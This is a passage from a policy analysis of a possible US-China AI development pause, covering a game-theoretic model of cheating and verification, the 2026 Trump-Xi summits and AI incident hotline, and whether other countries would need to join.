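The result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower that cheats during a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating would then gain little for a developer that only wanted to reach that level first, though it could gain a lot for a state that wanted a military advantage in the meantime.

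Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The threat to restart racing also has to be believable. When Gan uses the model's 80 percent risk from racing, the leader would at first rather let a cheat get ahead than race. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. Regardless of these numbers, an agreement that was easy to police in its first year becomes harder to police later if both sides keep adding chips.

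### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

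Trump ruled out going further almost immediately. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to what he called hoaxes, including climate change. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he also rejected joint work with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always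 take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

None of this slows AI development. In a crisis, a hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. But it relies on governments to report their own incidents, and a state secretly training a model would have no reason to call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

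Shared testing methods may matter more in the long run. If American and Chinese testers measured dangerous abilities in the same way, negotiators could later write a limit that both sides understood. IFP wants the United States to use the talks to work toward shared methods and to start preparing verification measures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

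### Whether two powers are enough

One argument for a small agreement is that the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. In Epoch AI's 2025 count, the United States had about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 percent. The two governments also have authority over nearly all the leading developers. Two parties can negotiate more easily than fifty, and each would lose enormously in a disaster. Russia never joined OPEC, but its government could commit Russian oil companies to joint production cuts through OPEC+. The American and Chinese governments could commit their AI companies more firmly, by law.

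Distrust is the more immediate obstacle to an agreement. In Gan's model, two countries can still end up racing even when an agreement would leave both better off, because neither gains by stopping alone. The model leaves out the harm inspections might do to national security. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack.

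A mutual pause also favors the leader because it preserves the gap between the two sides, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it second. In Gan's main example, each country expects to win half the control at stake in a race, and the agreement lasts until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. American negotiators might have to offer something in return, perhaps access to chips for serving customers.

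Trump's argument that a leader shouldn't cooperate is weak if the lead is shrinking. The United States can verify an agreement most easily while a Chinese breakout would still take many months. If it waits until the two countries are equally advanced, each will have less time to detect cheating. Trump might answer that the American lead will grow, and export controls could make that true for a year or two. Waiting would then do less harm.

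Scher and colleagues think third countries would need a couple of years to catch up with the United States and China if the two paused. That would be long enough for the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei wants, so an agreement of that length probably wouldn't need to include most other countries. Most of these countries also depend on chips that American companies design, and the two powers could restrict new supplies.

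A pause of five years or more would be harder to maintain. Chips already delivered would still work, open-weight models would give every government a starting point, and better methods would reduce the compute each one needed. China would also have to put pressure on countries it has been courting. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South. Those countries would have to accept limits set by a council on which they had no seat. The UAE left OPEC after its oil production capacity had outgrown its quota, and it could object to a long AI treaty for the same reason once the Abu Dhabi campus was running.
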